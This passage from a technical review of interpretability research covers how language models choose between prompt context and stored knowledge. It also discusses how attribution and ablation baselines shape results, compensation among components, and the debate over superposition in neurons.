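Ortu and colleagues found a different kind of head that favours the stored answer. Two heads in the last two layers of GPT-2 small accounted for about 70% of the total contribution favouring "Apple", by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit. Multiplying their attention to that word by five raised the share of stored answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%. More attention to the false word made the models less likely to repeat it, so attention weights alone are a poor guide to whether a model is using the prompt or its stored knowledge.

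Suppressing the prompt's answer doesn't always make the model give the stored one. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, GPT-2 small's share of stored answers rose from 5% to 50% without any change to the heads. When they also strengthened the two heads, the share rose to 94%, but that figure excludes the 1,403 of 4,329 prompts on which the model now gave neither answer. With those prompts included, the share is 64%.

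They also tested whether the prompt's opening words mattered. GPT-2 small gave the stored answer on 5.0% of prompts that began with "Redefine" and on 3.4% of those that began with "Fact Check". If the model selected its source based on what those words mean, it should have given the stored answer more often after "Fact Check". In Llama-3.1-8B, Dotsinski and colleagues could not find such influential heads, and their interventions raised the share of stored answers only from 15% to 22%.

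In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025), Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues looked for larger groups of heads in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Their method traces the answer's logit backwards through the network and estimates how much of it passed through each head. They compared questions that the model answered from a false passage with questions that it answered correctly without a passage. The 100 heads that mattered most for answering from the passage are the in-context heads, and the 100 at the other end of the ranking are the parametric heads.

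In Llama, removing 100 heads of the relevant kind lowered the score by 44 to 69%, depending on the setting. Removing parametric heads had little effect when a passage supplied the answer, but removing in-context heads also lowered the score somewhat when there was no passage, probably because some of them process the question. Kahardipraja and colleagues took the outputs of 40 such "task heads" on a question about one person and inserted them into a prompt containing another person's biography but no question. Llama then answered the missing question 95% of the time, against 18% with random heads.

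The same kind of test on parametric heads gave a weaker result. When Kahardipraja and colleagues took these heads' outputs from a statement about one person and inserted them into a question about another, Llama gave the first person's details 39% of the time, compared with 7% for random heads. The two groups also come from opposite ends of a ranking of 1,024 heads, and the researchers acknowledge that some heads in between serve both roles.

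### A direction that selects the source

The prompts in these experiments gave the models little or no indication of which source to use. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) added an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely only on it. They scored models by pair accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers correctly under both instructions. A model that always follows the same source therefore scores zero.

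Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached about 90% after fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, and 88% when given ten worked examples in the prompt instead. Minder and colleagues then searched the fine-tuned model for whatever carries the instruction.

1. They ran the same question with each instruction and copied attention outputs at the final token from one run into the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. The stated answer became likely only after layer 24, so the earlier layers apparently carry the choice of source rather than the answer.
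2. At layer 16, they looked for a single direction, $u$, that holds this choice. They replaced only the part of the vector that lies along $u$:

$$\tilde h_t=h_t-(u^\top h_t)\,u+(u^\top h_s)\,u$$

Here $h_t$ comes from the run they were changing and $h_s$ from the run with the opposite instruction. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted $u$ until the replacement made the opposite answer as likely as possible.

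3. They deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the component along $u$ by hand, to +6 for the context and −6 for stored knowledge. If the component was 2, for example, setting it to −6 subtracts 8 along $u$ and leaves everything else in the vector unchanged.

Setting this one number gave the fine-tuned model a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for written instructions. The same direction gave 73% in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had not been trained on the task. The base model scored 0% with the direction when the prompt had no worked examples, which Minder and colleagues attribute to its lack of instruction training. With ten examples in the prompt, the base model did better with the direction than with written instructions.

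The direction also worked on questions that needed an extra step of reasoning and on arithmetic with redefined numbers. The models it transferred between were all in the Llama-3.1 family. Minder and colleagues repeated the search on Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B and found a separate direction for each, which also transferred to other versions of the same model. The search method therefore works across families, but these results give no reason to expect Llama's direction to steer Gemma.

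### From control to explanation

The direction $u$ can determine whether an answer comes from the prompt or the weights, but something else may determine this when no instruction is present. Minder and colleagues chose $u$ for its power to flip answers and chose ±6 because those values worked well on validation questions, so their procedure was designed to produce successful steering.

Their evidence is strong for prompts with instructions. The replacement values in the second step came from real runs of the model, so an instruction to ignore the context must normally change the component along $u$, and that change is enough to alter the answer. The 73% result in the original instruct model also makes it unlikely that fine-tuning created the direction.

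The evidence that $u$ also affects answers to prompts without instructions is mainly a correlation of 0.91. Versions of the model that separated the two instructions more widely along $u$ did better at the task. But each data point is a whole model tested with instructions, so the correlation doesn't show that Llama answers "London" to one uninstructed prompt and "Warsaw" to another because of their values along $u$. An experimenter could test that by recording the value along $u$ on conflicts without instructions and checking whether it predicts the answer. Holding the value constant would then show whether the country's fame or the wording of the question still affects the answer.

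*Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) extended the analysis to several kinds of interaction between the prompt and stored knowledge. In its experiments, the values along a single direction overlapped, and separating the two contributions took at least two directions. This is compatible with Minder and colleagues' result, because one number may be enough to determine which source the model uses even if it can't show how much each source contributed.

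### What shifts the balance

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families and added five other kinds of fact.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger model | more stored answers overall, but the trend varies by family |
| More frequently mentioned country | more stored answers in 17 of 31 models, with no such trend in Qwen3-14B or 32B |
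| Further training after pretraining | stored answers fall by 13 points on average in Qwen3 and rise by 21 in Ministral-3 Instruct |
| Coherent false passage instead of one sentence | more stated answers in all 31 models |
| Second copy of the false sentence | stated answers reach 85 to 97% in every Pythia model |
| 128 tokens of unrelated prose before the question | stated answers rise from 29 to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but fall by 39 points in Ministral-3 3B Base |
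| "Of course, the capital of … is" instead of a question | stored answers rise from 0 to 95% in Qwen3-14B |

The last result is the strongest evidence against any claim that a model consistently favors one source. With the question format, Qwen3-14B appears not to use its stored capitals at all, but a change to the prompt that includes two extra words at the start of a sentence almost completely reverses this.

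The effect of size seems to contradict Wei and colleagues, who found that larger models followed exchanged labels more often. Both results are possible if copying and recall each get stronger with size. Many consistent demonstrations support copying more strongly than a single false sentence does. The share of facts that Pythia recalls when the prompt doesn't contradict them rises from 13% in the smallest model tested to 53% in the largest.

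Yu and colleagues found the frequency effect by counting names in Pythia's training text. Fouilhé and colleagues had to estimate frequency from general word counts, and a poor estimate may explain why they did not find the effect in the larger Qwen3 models. The effect may also be absent because these models, which trained on about 120 times as much text as Pythia, learned even obscure capitals well.

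Making a false answer more plausible doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to repeat it. Ortu and colleagues found that models gave the stored answer more often when the false word in the prompt was closer in meaning to the correct one. For the most similar pairs, Pythia-6.9B gave the stored answer almost 45% of the time. We would expect the opposite if models repeated false statements because they were plausible. Putting the false answer in a coherent passage does make a model more likely to give it, but such a passage also repeats and elaborates the claim, so plausibility may not be the cause.

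*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. When a false sentence came before the question, Claude followed it 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the models answered first and then saw the false sentence, these rates fell to 85% and 84%. In the second case, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the subject's Wikipedia page views lowered the odds of following the false sentence by 31 to 40%, depending on the model.

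Jeripity Venkata treats the two conditions as different regimes, with fame mattering mainly in the second, but the results could also fit fame having the same effect in both. That effect would be nearly invisible in the first condition, because a pull of one nat towards the stored answer lowers a 99% probability of following the sentence only to 97%, while it lowers an 85% probability to 68%. The second condition also puts the model's earlier answer into the prompt, so the model can copy the correct answer as well as recall it.

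Facts that change or are disputed may behave differently from stable facts, such as who directed a film. The weights may hold several competing answers for such changing or disputed facts, which *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) discusses. In Jeripity Venkata's set of more stable facts, the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry had no measurable effect after accounting for fame.

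The same study gives the clearest evidence of judgement about which source to use. The models almost always answered from the document when told to use only that, but they still followed it on 6 to 71% of questions, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. Instructions can therefore change which source a model uses, but some models usually follow the document's false sentence even when instructed to rely on what they know.

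### A switch or a sum

A model that must name one city gives one answer whether it switches between the prompt and its stored knowledge or adds many small contributions from both. The percentage of prompts on which it gives each answer therefore can't distinguish the two mechanisms. The logit of the losing answer is more informative, because a switch that turned off recall should leave the stored answer with a low logit. In GPT-2 small, the logits of "Google", the prompt's answer, and "Apple", the stored answer, both rose from below 1 to about 15 by the last layer, although "Apple" would gain something even without recall because it is the name of a technology company.

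For ordinary conflicts between the prompt and the weights, the evidence favours several graded influences over a single switch. Fame, repetition and wording all shift the balance, and some attention heads promote an answer while others suppress it. A single switch could respond to all these influences, but it would then do little more than add them up. The fine-tuned Llama comes closer to a switch, since the instruction sets a value by layer 16 and later layers load the matching answer. Qwen3-4B's repeat-label gate falls in between, because it changes how strongly the demonstrations count but doesn't select the label.

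However, an attention head's pull toward the prompt or the weights isn't fixed. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, removed attention heads from Gemma-2B one at a time. Removing one head raised the probability of the capital stated in the prompt by 0.13 when the prompt held a single false sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when the prompt held a coherent false passage. Two of the four most influential heads reversed like this. The effects of removing several heads also weren't additive. On the coherent passages, removing the head whose removal helped most raised the probability of the capital stored in the weights from 0.03 to 0.12. Removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

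## Why a prediction does not divide neatly between prompt and weights

It seems reasonable to ask what share of a prediction came from the prompt and what share from pretraining. In most cases that question has no single answer, for these reasons:

1. Crediting a source with part of a prediction requires a baseline, which is what the model would have predicted without that source.
2. Experimenters can choose the baseline without the prompt in several ways, and the choices give different results.
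3. No baseline without pretraining exists, because a model learns to read prompts during pretraining.
4. The effect of one source often depends on the other. Part of the prediction then exists only because both are present, and any rule for sharing out that part is a convention.

A figure such as "60% from the prompt" therefore describes the model only in combination with a baseline and a sharing rule.

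In the example of reviews labelled "foo" and "bar", the contribution credited to the demonstrations depends on the baseline. An experimenter could remove the prompt's contribution by deleting the demonstrations. That leaves only "I asked for my money back" and an arrow, and neither label is at all likely to come next. Compared with that baseline, the demonstrations supply both the labels and the code that links them to complaints and praise. If the experimenter shuffles the labels instead, the baseline prompt still establishes the format and the two possible answers, so the demonstrations are credited only with the code.

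Removing pretraining would mean resetting the weights to random values. The resulting network would guess more or less at random on any prompt, so by this comparison pretraining accounts for the whole margin, even though no training text contained the code. Training a new network on the labelling task alone would only replace one kind of pretraining with another. The small transformers that Gao and Gao trained from scratch had no knowledge of language, but they could look up labels only because their training had rewarded it.

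The ability to use a prompt can also develop late in pretraining. Gao and Gao gave the same thirty pairs of prompts to five checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. The model could copy a repeated label after 42 billion training tokens, the earliest checkpoint tested, but it could match labels to classes only by 630 billion. Since the prompts were the same, what seems to be the demonstrations' contribution also depended on another few hundred billion tokens of pretraining.

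### The part that needs both sources

The problem becomes easier if the experimenter considers one removable piece of pretraining knowledge, such as the meanings of the label words. Let $f(d,k)$ be the margin, where $d$ is 1 if the prompt has demonstrations and 0 if it doesn't, and $k$ is 1 if the labels have a useful meaning and 0 if they are arbitrary. Then

$$f(1,1)=f(0,0)+\bigl[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\bigr]+\bigl[f(0,1)-f(0,0)\bigr]+I$$

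$$I=f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)$$

The bracketed terms are the effect of the demonstrations alone and the effect of word meaning alone. The interaction, $I$, is the effect of both together minus the sum of their separate effects.

Suppose the margin is 0 nats with neither source, 2 with only the demonstrations, 1 with only word meaning, and 5 with both. The interaction is then 2 nats. If an experimenter removes the sources one at a time and credits each with the drop it causes, the credit each source gets depends on the order of removal.

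| Order of removal | Credit to the demonstrations | Credit to word meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations first | 4 nats (80%) | 1 nat (20%) |
| Word meaning first | 2 nats (40%) | 3 nats (60%) |
| Average of both orders | 3 nats (60%) | 2 nats (40%) |

This average is called the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that here splits the interaction equally. The convention is sensible, but the model may not contain anything that corresponds to an equal split.

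The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. If each source adds 2 nats to the log-odds of the correct label, whether or not the other is present, the interaction in nats is zero. In probabilities, starting from an even choice between two labels, either source alone raises the correct label from 50% to 88%, and both together raise it to 98%. The separate gains add up to 76 percentage points but the joint gain is 48, so the interaction is −28 points.

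Large negative interactions occur when the prompt and the weights hold the same information. If either one alone gives a margin of 5 nats, and both together also give 5, then removing just one leaves the margin unchanged. Testing them one at a time would therefore make it look as if neither matters.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) created this kind of overlap on purpose in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They studied context attribution methods, which score each passage in a prompt by how much the model's response depends on it. They fine-tuned three models with 8 to 32 billion weights on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then asked them multiple-choice questions accompanied by six passages, three from that collection and three from texts the models had not seen in fine-tuning.

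Fine-tuning changed which passages ranked highest. Across four attribution methods, agreement between the rankings before and after was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. For the three methods that score a passage by its effect on the response's probability, scores generally fell once the weights held the same knowledge. Trinh and colleagues also adapted the methods to classify whether each passage came from the fine-tuning texts. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for random guessing.

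They call the falling scores unfaithful because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score, but a low score can accurately measure the effect of deleting the passage. The test behind the 52% is also harsh, because it defined the correct answer as where each passage came from, and a model can still read a passage from the prompt after training on it. The firmer conclusion is that a score applies to a particular pairing of prompt and model. A low score may mean that the passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew its contents.

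### Demonstrations count for more when labels are words

For Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao's $R$, the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, and $P$, the part that follows the meanings of the labels, seem to divide the margin cleanly. Testing whether the two parts really add requires a third margin, because $R$ and $P$ are calculated from only two.

If the pull of the demonstrations, $D$, and the pull of word meaning, $M$, simply add, the margin should be $D+sM$, where $s$ is +1 for the natural labels, −1 when they are swapped and 0 for arbitrary labels. Arbitrary labels should then give a margin of $D$, which equals $R$, or 2.87 nats. The actual margins were 1.62 nats with "foo" and "bar" and 1.57 with the invented words "zorp" and "quil". Different sentences can't explain the gap, because each prompt appeared in four versions that differed only in the two labels.

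The prediction also fails in the other sizes of Qwen3 that Gao and Gao tested.

| Weights | $R$ with word labels | Margin with foo and bar | Margin with zorp and quil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 0.87 | 1.12 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 1.62 | 1.57 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.43 | 1.88 |

The effect of size on the discrepancy depends on which arbitrary labels serve as the baseline. As size increases, $R$ falls from 3.3 to 1.6 times the margin for foo and bar, but rises from 1.7 to 2.1 times the margin for zorp and quil.

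Gao and Gao attribute the extra pull to the 110 heads they had to add to the circuit for word labels. Seventy-three of these are in layers 16 to 27, and the strongest gave 40 to 70% of their attention to labels that matched the answer. With arbitrary labels, these heads attended in the same way but barely affected the margin.

This suggests that the heads find the right label in both cases, but that copying it can have a larger effect when it is a word like "animal". The difference per head could be small. If each of the 73 heads added 0.02 nats more for a word than for an arbitrary token, and the effects summed, the total would be about 1.5 nats, enough to fill the gap.

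Another possible cause is that the model stores clearer class information when the labels are words. Even when swapped, "animal" and "food" show that the topic of the sentences matters, whereas with "foo" and "bar" the model has to work out which feature to use. The similar attention patterns are evidence against this explanation for the extra heads, but not for the rest of the circuit. Moving the stored class information from a prompt with word labels into the same prompt with arbitrary labels would test the explanation directly.

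$R$ may also average two different strengths. Suppose word meaning always contributes 1.5 nats, while the demonstrations contribute 3.9 when they agree with it and 1.85 when they oppose it. The margins would again be 5.40 and 0.35 and $R$ about 2.87, although the demonstrations would have that effect on no prompt.

If Gao and Gao's explanation is right, it is hard to say whether the extra 1.25 nats should be attributed to the prompt or to pretraining. Pretraining gave the heads the ability to promote "animal", and they use it here because the demonstrations paired that word with the right class.

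### What replaces a removed component

The same problem arises inside the model, because the value that replaces an ablated head's output is also a baseline.

Gao and Gao tested whether their named heads were enough by keeping 67 of them at the final arrow and replacing the output of about a thousand others. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the margin for invented-word labels fell from 1.13 to −0.79 nats. Keeping a random set of heads gave −0.83 and keeping none gave −0.82, so the named heads did no better than chance on this test. When the replacements came instead from prompts of the same kind with the same pair of labels, the named heads, by then 79, preserved about 60% of the margin, while random heads preserved little or none.

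An average over similar prompts keeps what those prompts have in common, such as the list format and the fact that one of two labels must come next. An average over ordinary text loses these features too. It was also about 2.5 times further from the heads' normal outputs than the average over the experimental prompts. According to Gao and Gao, replacing a thousand heads' outputs with such values gives the late layers an input unlike any they received in training, and no selection of heads can then perform well.

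A reference prompt can also be too similar to the original. In an earlier version of the test, the reference prompt used the same sentences with a different pair of invented labels, so the supposedly removed heads still carried useful information about the classes. The named heads appeared to do 0.49 nats better than the full model. With a properly matched reference prompt, they did 0.28 nats worse.

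Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found similar sensitivity in a well-known circuit in GPT-2. This circuit supplies the missing name in sentences about two people, like those Chen and colleagues gave Pythia. In the original study, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues varied the replacement values, whether they cut whole components or single connections, and which token positions they changed. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero.

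Researchers examined a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, so its workings are known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing that signal with the one from another input changes nothing, which suggests that the connection is unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros breaks the program. Both results are correct, and whether the connection counts as necessary depends on whether working out positions is considered part of the task.

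Much of what pretraining contributes to the review prompt, such as the ability to read English, is constant in this way. Substituting values from a matched reference leaves that contribution in place. Substituting zeros removes it, but can also disrupt later components unrelated to the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that its circuits needed more components to keep working when the rest were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with averages.

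*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component's output with whichever constant harms the model's performance least. A constant carries no information about the individual prompt, so if one constant does more harm than another, the extra harm comes from disrupting later layers. Using the best constant therefore gives a principled measure of how well the model can do without the component's prompt-specific output. It still doesn't separate the prompt's contribution from that of pretraining, because the best constant for a set of labelling prompts can carry whatever information those prompts share.

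Scoring adds another choice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures a circuit's faithfulness relative to the model with everything ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m$ is the average margin or another measure of performance. In Gao and Gao's matched test, the circuit kept 59% of the raw margin for invented words and 49% for symbols such as foo and bar. If "nothing" means that no heads remain at the arrow, the formula gives 51% for invented words and 59% for symbols. In the same experiment, the circuit therefore looks more complete for invented words when measured by the raw margin, but more complete for symbols when measured by the formula.

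### Separating a head's average behaviour from its response to a prompt

Despite these problems, an experimenter can still get a definite result by holding the weights fixed and changing the prompt, or by holding the prompt fixed and comparing two checkpoints. Minder and colleagues could switch Llama between answering from the prompt and answering from stored knowledge without first deciding what percentage of an answer came from each. A partial division can also be useful if the researchers state its baseline.

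In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella use an attention head's average behaviour on ordinary text as a baseline. They call this baseline a mean field, a physics term for an average that replaces many individual interactions.

1. Run the model on about two million tokens of web text. For each pair of tokens $s$ and $t$, record the average attention, $W_{st}$, that the head gives from $s$ to $t$ when both are present. Also record the average value vector, $\mu_t$, that it reads from $t$.
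2. For a new prompt ending in $s$, rescale the average attention over the tokens present so that it sums to one, and mix their average values. If no token repeats, the predicted output is

$$\hat z=\sum_t \hat A_t\,\mu_t,\qquad \hat A_t=\frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'}W_{st'}}$$

3. Compare this with the head's real output, $z$. The deviation is one minus the cosine between the two vectors, so it is 0 if they point the same way.

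For example, if the average attention from the arrow is 0.06 to "bar", 0.03 to "foo" and 0.01 to everything else in the prompt, the predicted shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. A head that gives "foo" 90% is responding to something in this prompt that the averages don't capture. The difference between the real and predicted outputs splits exactly into two terms:

$$z-\hat z=\sum_t (A_t-\hat A_t)\,v_t+\sum_t \hat A_t\,(v_t-\mu_t)$$

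$A_t$ and $v_t$ are the actual attention and values. The first sum comes from unusual attention, and the second comes from tokens whose content the surrounding text has changed.

The method gives further evidence that models learn to read prompts during pretraining. Adler and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with these predictions in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion weights. For roughly the first hundred training steps, the replacement barely raised the models' loss, although training lowered it by more than three nats in that time. The predictions ignore word order, so the heads were not yet making good use of it. The increase in loss from the replacement grew sharply from about step 128 in all three models and kept growing after induction heads formed.

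In trained models, the deviation was larger on prompts that require more use of context.

| Prompt | Deviation in GPT-2 | Added loss (nats) | Deviation in Gemma-2 2B | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, partly repeated | 0.46 | 9.19 | 0.54 | 14.01 |
| Five demonstrations of a task | 0.37 | 9.90 | 0.50 | 18.02 |
| Web text | 0.29 | 2.36 | 0.47 | 2.36 |
| Random tokens, no useful repeat | 0.29 | −0.82 | 0.41 | 2.00 |

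The added loss measures how much worse the model predicts when its attention is replaced with its predicted average. GPT-2 deviates as much on useless random tokens as on web text, mostly because its attention is unusual on sequences so unlike the corpus. A large deviation can therefore reflect a strange prompt, even if the model learned nothing from it. Adler and colleagues also caution that the measure separates these kinds of prompt but doesn't rank prompts of the same kind.

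Subtracting the average can help isolate a task. Adler and colleagues built function vectors for Gemma-2 2B, using heads chosen by Todd and colleagues' interventions. Subtracting each head's corpus average raised accuracy from 57 to 82% on opposites and from 47 to 87% on past tenses. It helped on three other tasks and made no difference on the sixth. The subtraction never helped with heads chosen by their deviation. On country capitals, those heads scored 1% with or without it, compared with 91% for the heads chosen by intervention.

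The averages depend on the chosen corpus, and Adler and colleagues estimated them reliably only for the 1,000 most common tokens, which for Pythia make up about 65% of the text. The Pythia results held when they extended the estimates to the 4,000 most common tokens, which make up 80% of the text.

A more basic limit is that the average and the deviation each depend on both the prompt and the weights. The average describes a trained model reading text, and the prediction for a new prompt already uses that prompt's tokens. The deviation also depends on weights learned in pretraining. Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's 144 heads by how far their behaviour, averaged over many contexts, departed from the prediction. The top twenty included three induction heads and five heads that carry information about position. The previous-token heads that supply the induction heads came near the bottom,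 because attending one token back produces ordinary word-pair statistics on average. The two halves of the copying circuit therefore rank at opposite ends, although neither can copy from the prompt without the other.

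## Why the responsible components are hard to find

In Qwen3-4B, removing components one at a time to see which removals change the prediction barely detects the lookup that Gao and Gao traced. Removing any one head lowered the margin by at most 0.14 nats, and removing the most important reader (a head that copies matching labels to the final arrow) lowered it by only 0.09. Removing twenty readers together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, on a type of prompt where it averaged about 0.68, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. Removing the 24 brakes, which push against the most recent label, raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads.

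### Many heads, each with a small effect

Gao and Gao explain these large groups by how little each head can write. Suppose head $i$ gives the matching labels a share $m_i$ of its attention. Let $\Delta v$ be the difference between the vectors stored at the two labels, $W_i$ the matrix that the head applies to whatever it copies, $w$ the direction that raises the correct label's logit relative to the other's, and $\rho$ the final rescaling. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the head's direct contribution to the margin, $c_i$, has a ceiling:

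$$c_i\le\frac{m_i\,\lVert W_i\,\Delta v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}{\rho}$$

If no head can contribute more than $\beta$ nats, a margin of $M$ nats requires at least $M/\beta$ heads, rounded up. In Qwen3-4B, no head directly contributes more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads. A 1.3-nat change between two prompts could come from as few as four heads, because each head's contribution can change by up to 0.4 nats, from +0.2 to −0.2.

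Qwen3-4B uses far more heads than this minimum. When the query changed class, 14 heads supplied half of the direct change in the margin, and 46 supplied 80%. The bound covers only heads' direct effect on the logits. The two heads that encode the query's class moved the margin by 0.53 nats, well above 0.2, because later heads act on their output. In principle, a few readers could have a large effect in the same way.

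To test whether a few readers are enough, Gao and Gao multiplied the output of three strong ones. Doubling it raised the margin by 0.40 nats for invented-word labels and 0.25 for symbols. Removing seventeen other readers lowered the margin by 0.89 and 0.50 nats, and quadrupling the output of the three reduced those losses only to 0.46 and 0.44. Multiplying it by eight gave worse results. Gao and Gao conclude that the other readers carry information that these three lack, and leave open why training spread the task across so many readers. The amplified outputs are also unfamiliar input for later layers, which may account for some of the remaining loss.

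Llama-3.2-3B is a harder case because heads with small individual effects can have a large effect together. Gao and Gao removed each of the 288 heads in its upper layers in turn. No removal moved the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and only 17 moved it by more than 0.03. At least seven of the 24 heads that ranked highest as brakes therefore had individual effects of 0.03 nats or less. Yet removing all 24 at once, on new prompts, raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads. Removing the top twenty readers lowered it by 0.56 nats.

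Single-head tests can therefore produce a useful ranking even when no head stands out. The new prompts are essential because a ranking of 288 tiny effects will partly reflect noise. The experimenter also has to separate heads with opposite effects. If the effects in Qwen3-4B were additive, removing the twenty readers along with thirteen brakes of average strength would leave the margin almost unchanged.

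### Compensation and opposition

Later layers can compensate for much of the effect of ablating a component, so ablation understates the component's role. *The Hydra Effect* measured this compensation in a DeepMind model with seven billion weights, on 1,209 factual prompts. It compared each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer with the fall in that logit when the layer was ablated. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the contribution. Without compensation, we would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer may also disrupt later ones. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit.

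They did this in two ways. A later attention layer wrote more in favour of the same answer, and late MLPs, which normally push the leading answer down, pushed less. With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

| Component | Contribution before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| The ablated attention layer | +2.0 | 0 |
| A later attention layer | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Late MLPs | −1.2 | −0.4 |
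| Total | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The layer contributed 2.0 nats, but removing it causes a net loss of only 0.6. A layer that contributed 0.8 nats and triggered no reaction in later layers would look more important in an ablation study, because removing it would lose the full 0.8.

Researchers had already seen the first kind of reaction in GPT-2 small's circuit for supplying a missing name. When they removed the heads that copy the name, backup heads took over some of the copying. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. The DeepMind model was trained without dropout and still compensated, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

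The second kind of reaction comes from copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues described in 2023, and needs no backup. When the model is about to repeat a token from the prompt, a late head attends to the token's earlier occurrence and lowers its logit. Removing a head that was copying the token weakens the prediction that reaches the suppressing head, which then attends to the token less and lowers its logit by less. The two GPT-2 heads that lowered the logit of "Google" in the iPhone prompts behave like this, and Gao and Gao compare their brakes to such heads.

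Even the final rescaling can partly compensate for a removed head. It divides the residual stream by its overall size, so if removing a head shrinks the stream by 5%, every other contribution grows by about 5%.

An experimenter can limit these reactions by holding later components at their original values. When Gao and Gao did this with the late MLPs in Qwen3-4B, the effect of the two query heads rose from 0.53 to 0.66 nats, so the MLPs normally cancel about a fifth of the heads' effect. *The Hydra Effect* also found that compensation was fairly regular. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit to the layer's direct contribution explained 92% of the variation in compensation across prompts. Ablation results are therefore still informative about what a layer contributes.

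Researchers can't always tell whether compensation has occurred. Gao and Gao predicted that removing the seven late heads with the largest direct contributions would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but it fell by only 0.16. Compensation could explain the shortfall, but the 95% interval ran from a drop of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24, so the result is compatible with both the prediction and no effect.

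### Neurons with more than one use

A component may also do several jobs, so removing it disrupts all of them. In SmolLM3, removing the heads that detect repeated labels raised the average margin when it should have lowered it. Gao and Gao attribute this to other information that those heads carry.

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in neurons, the individual entries of an MLP's wide middle layer. Many neurons respond to inputs that seem unrelated. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using slightly overlapping directions in activation space, one for each concept.

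Two neurons are enough to show how superposition works and how it can fail. Their activations form a plane, which can represent five concepts as directions 72 degrees apart. If only concept A is active, with strength 1, reading along A's direction gives 1, and reading along the next direction, B's, gives 0.31. A threshold can remove that interference. But if A and C, the concepts on either side of B, are both active with strength 1, reading along B gives 0.62 and reading along A or C gives only 0.19. The network would then detect B, which is absent. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once. It works much better with thousands of neurons, because they allow many more directions that barely overlap.

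If neurons hold concepts this way, studying them one by one is the wrong approach. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a short list of features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cautions that a neuron with several meanings doesn't prove superposition, because such neurons can arise in other ways.

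In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the famous examples of neurons with several unrelated meanings were misread. In this view, the neuron known for responding to both cats and cars is responding to pointed shapes. Other neurons add associated meanings during training. For example, one that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

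In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. The neurons haven't changed, so the rise must come from better tools and a different standard. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the new standard too loose and called Cammarata's essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

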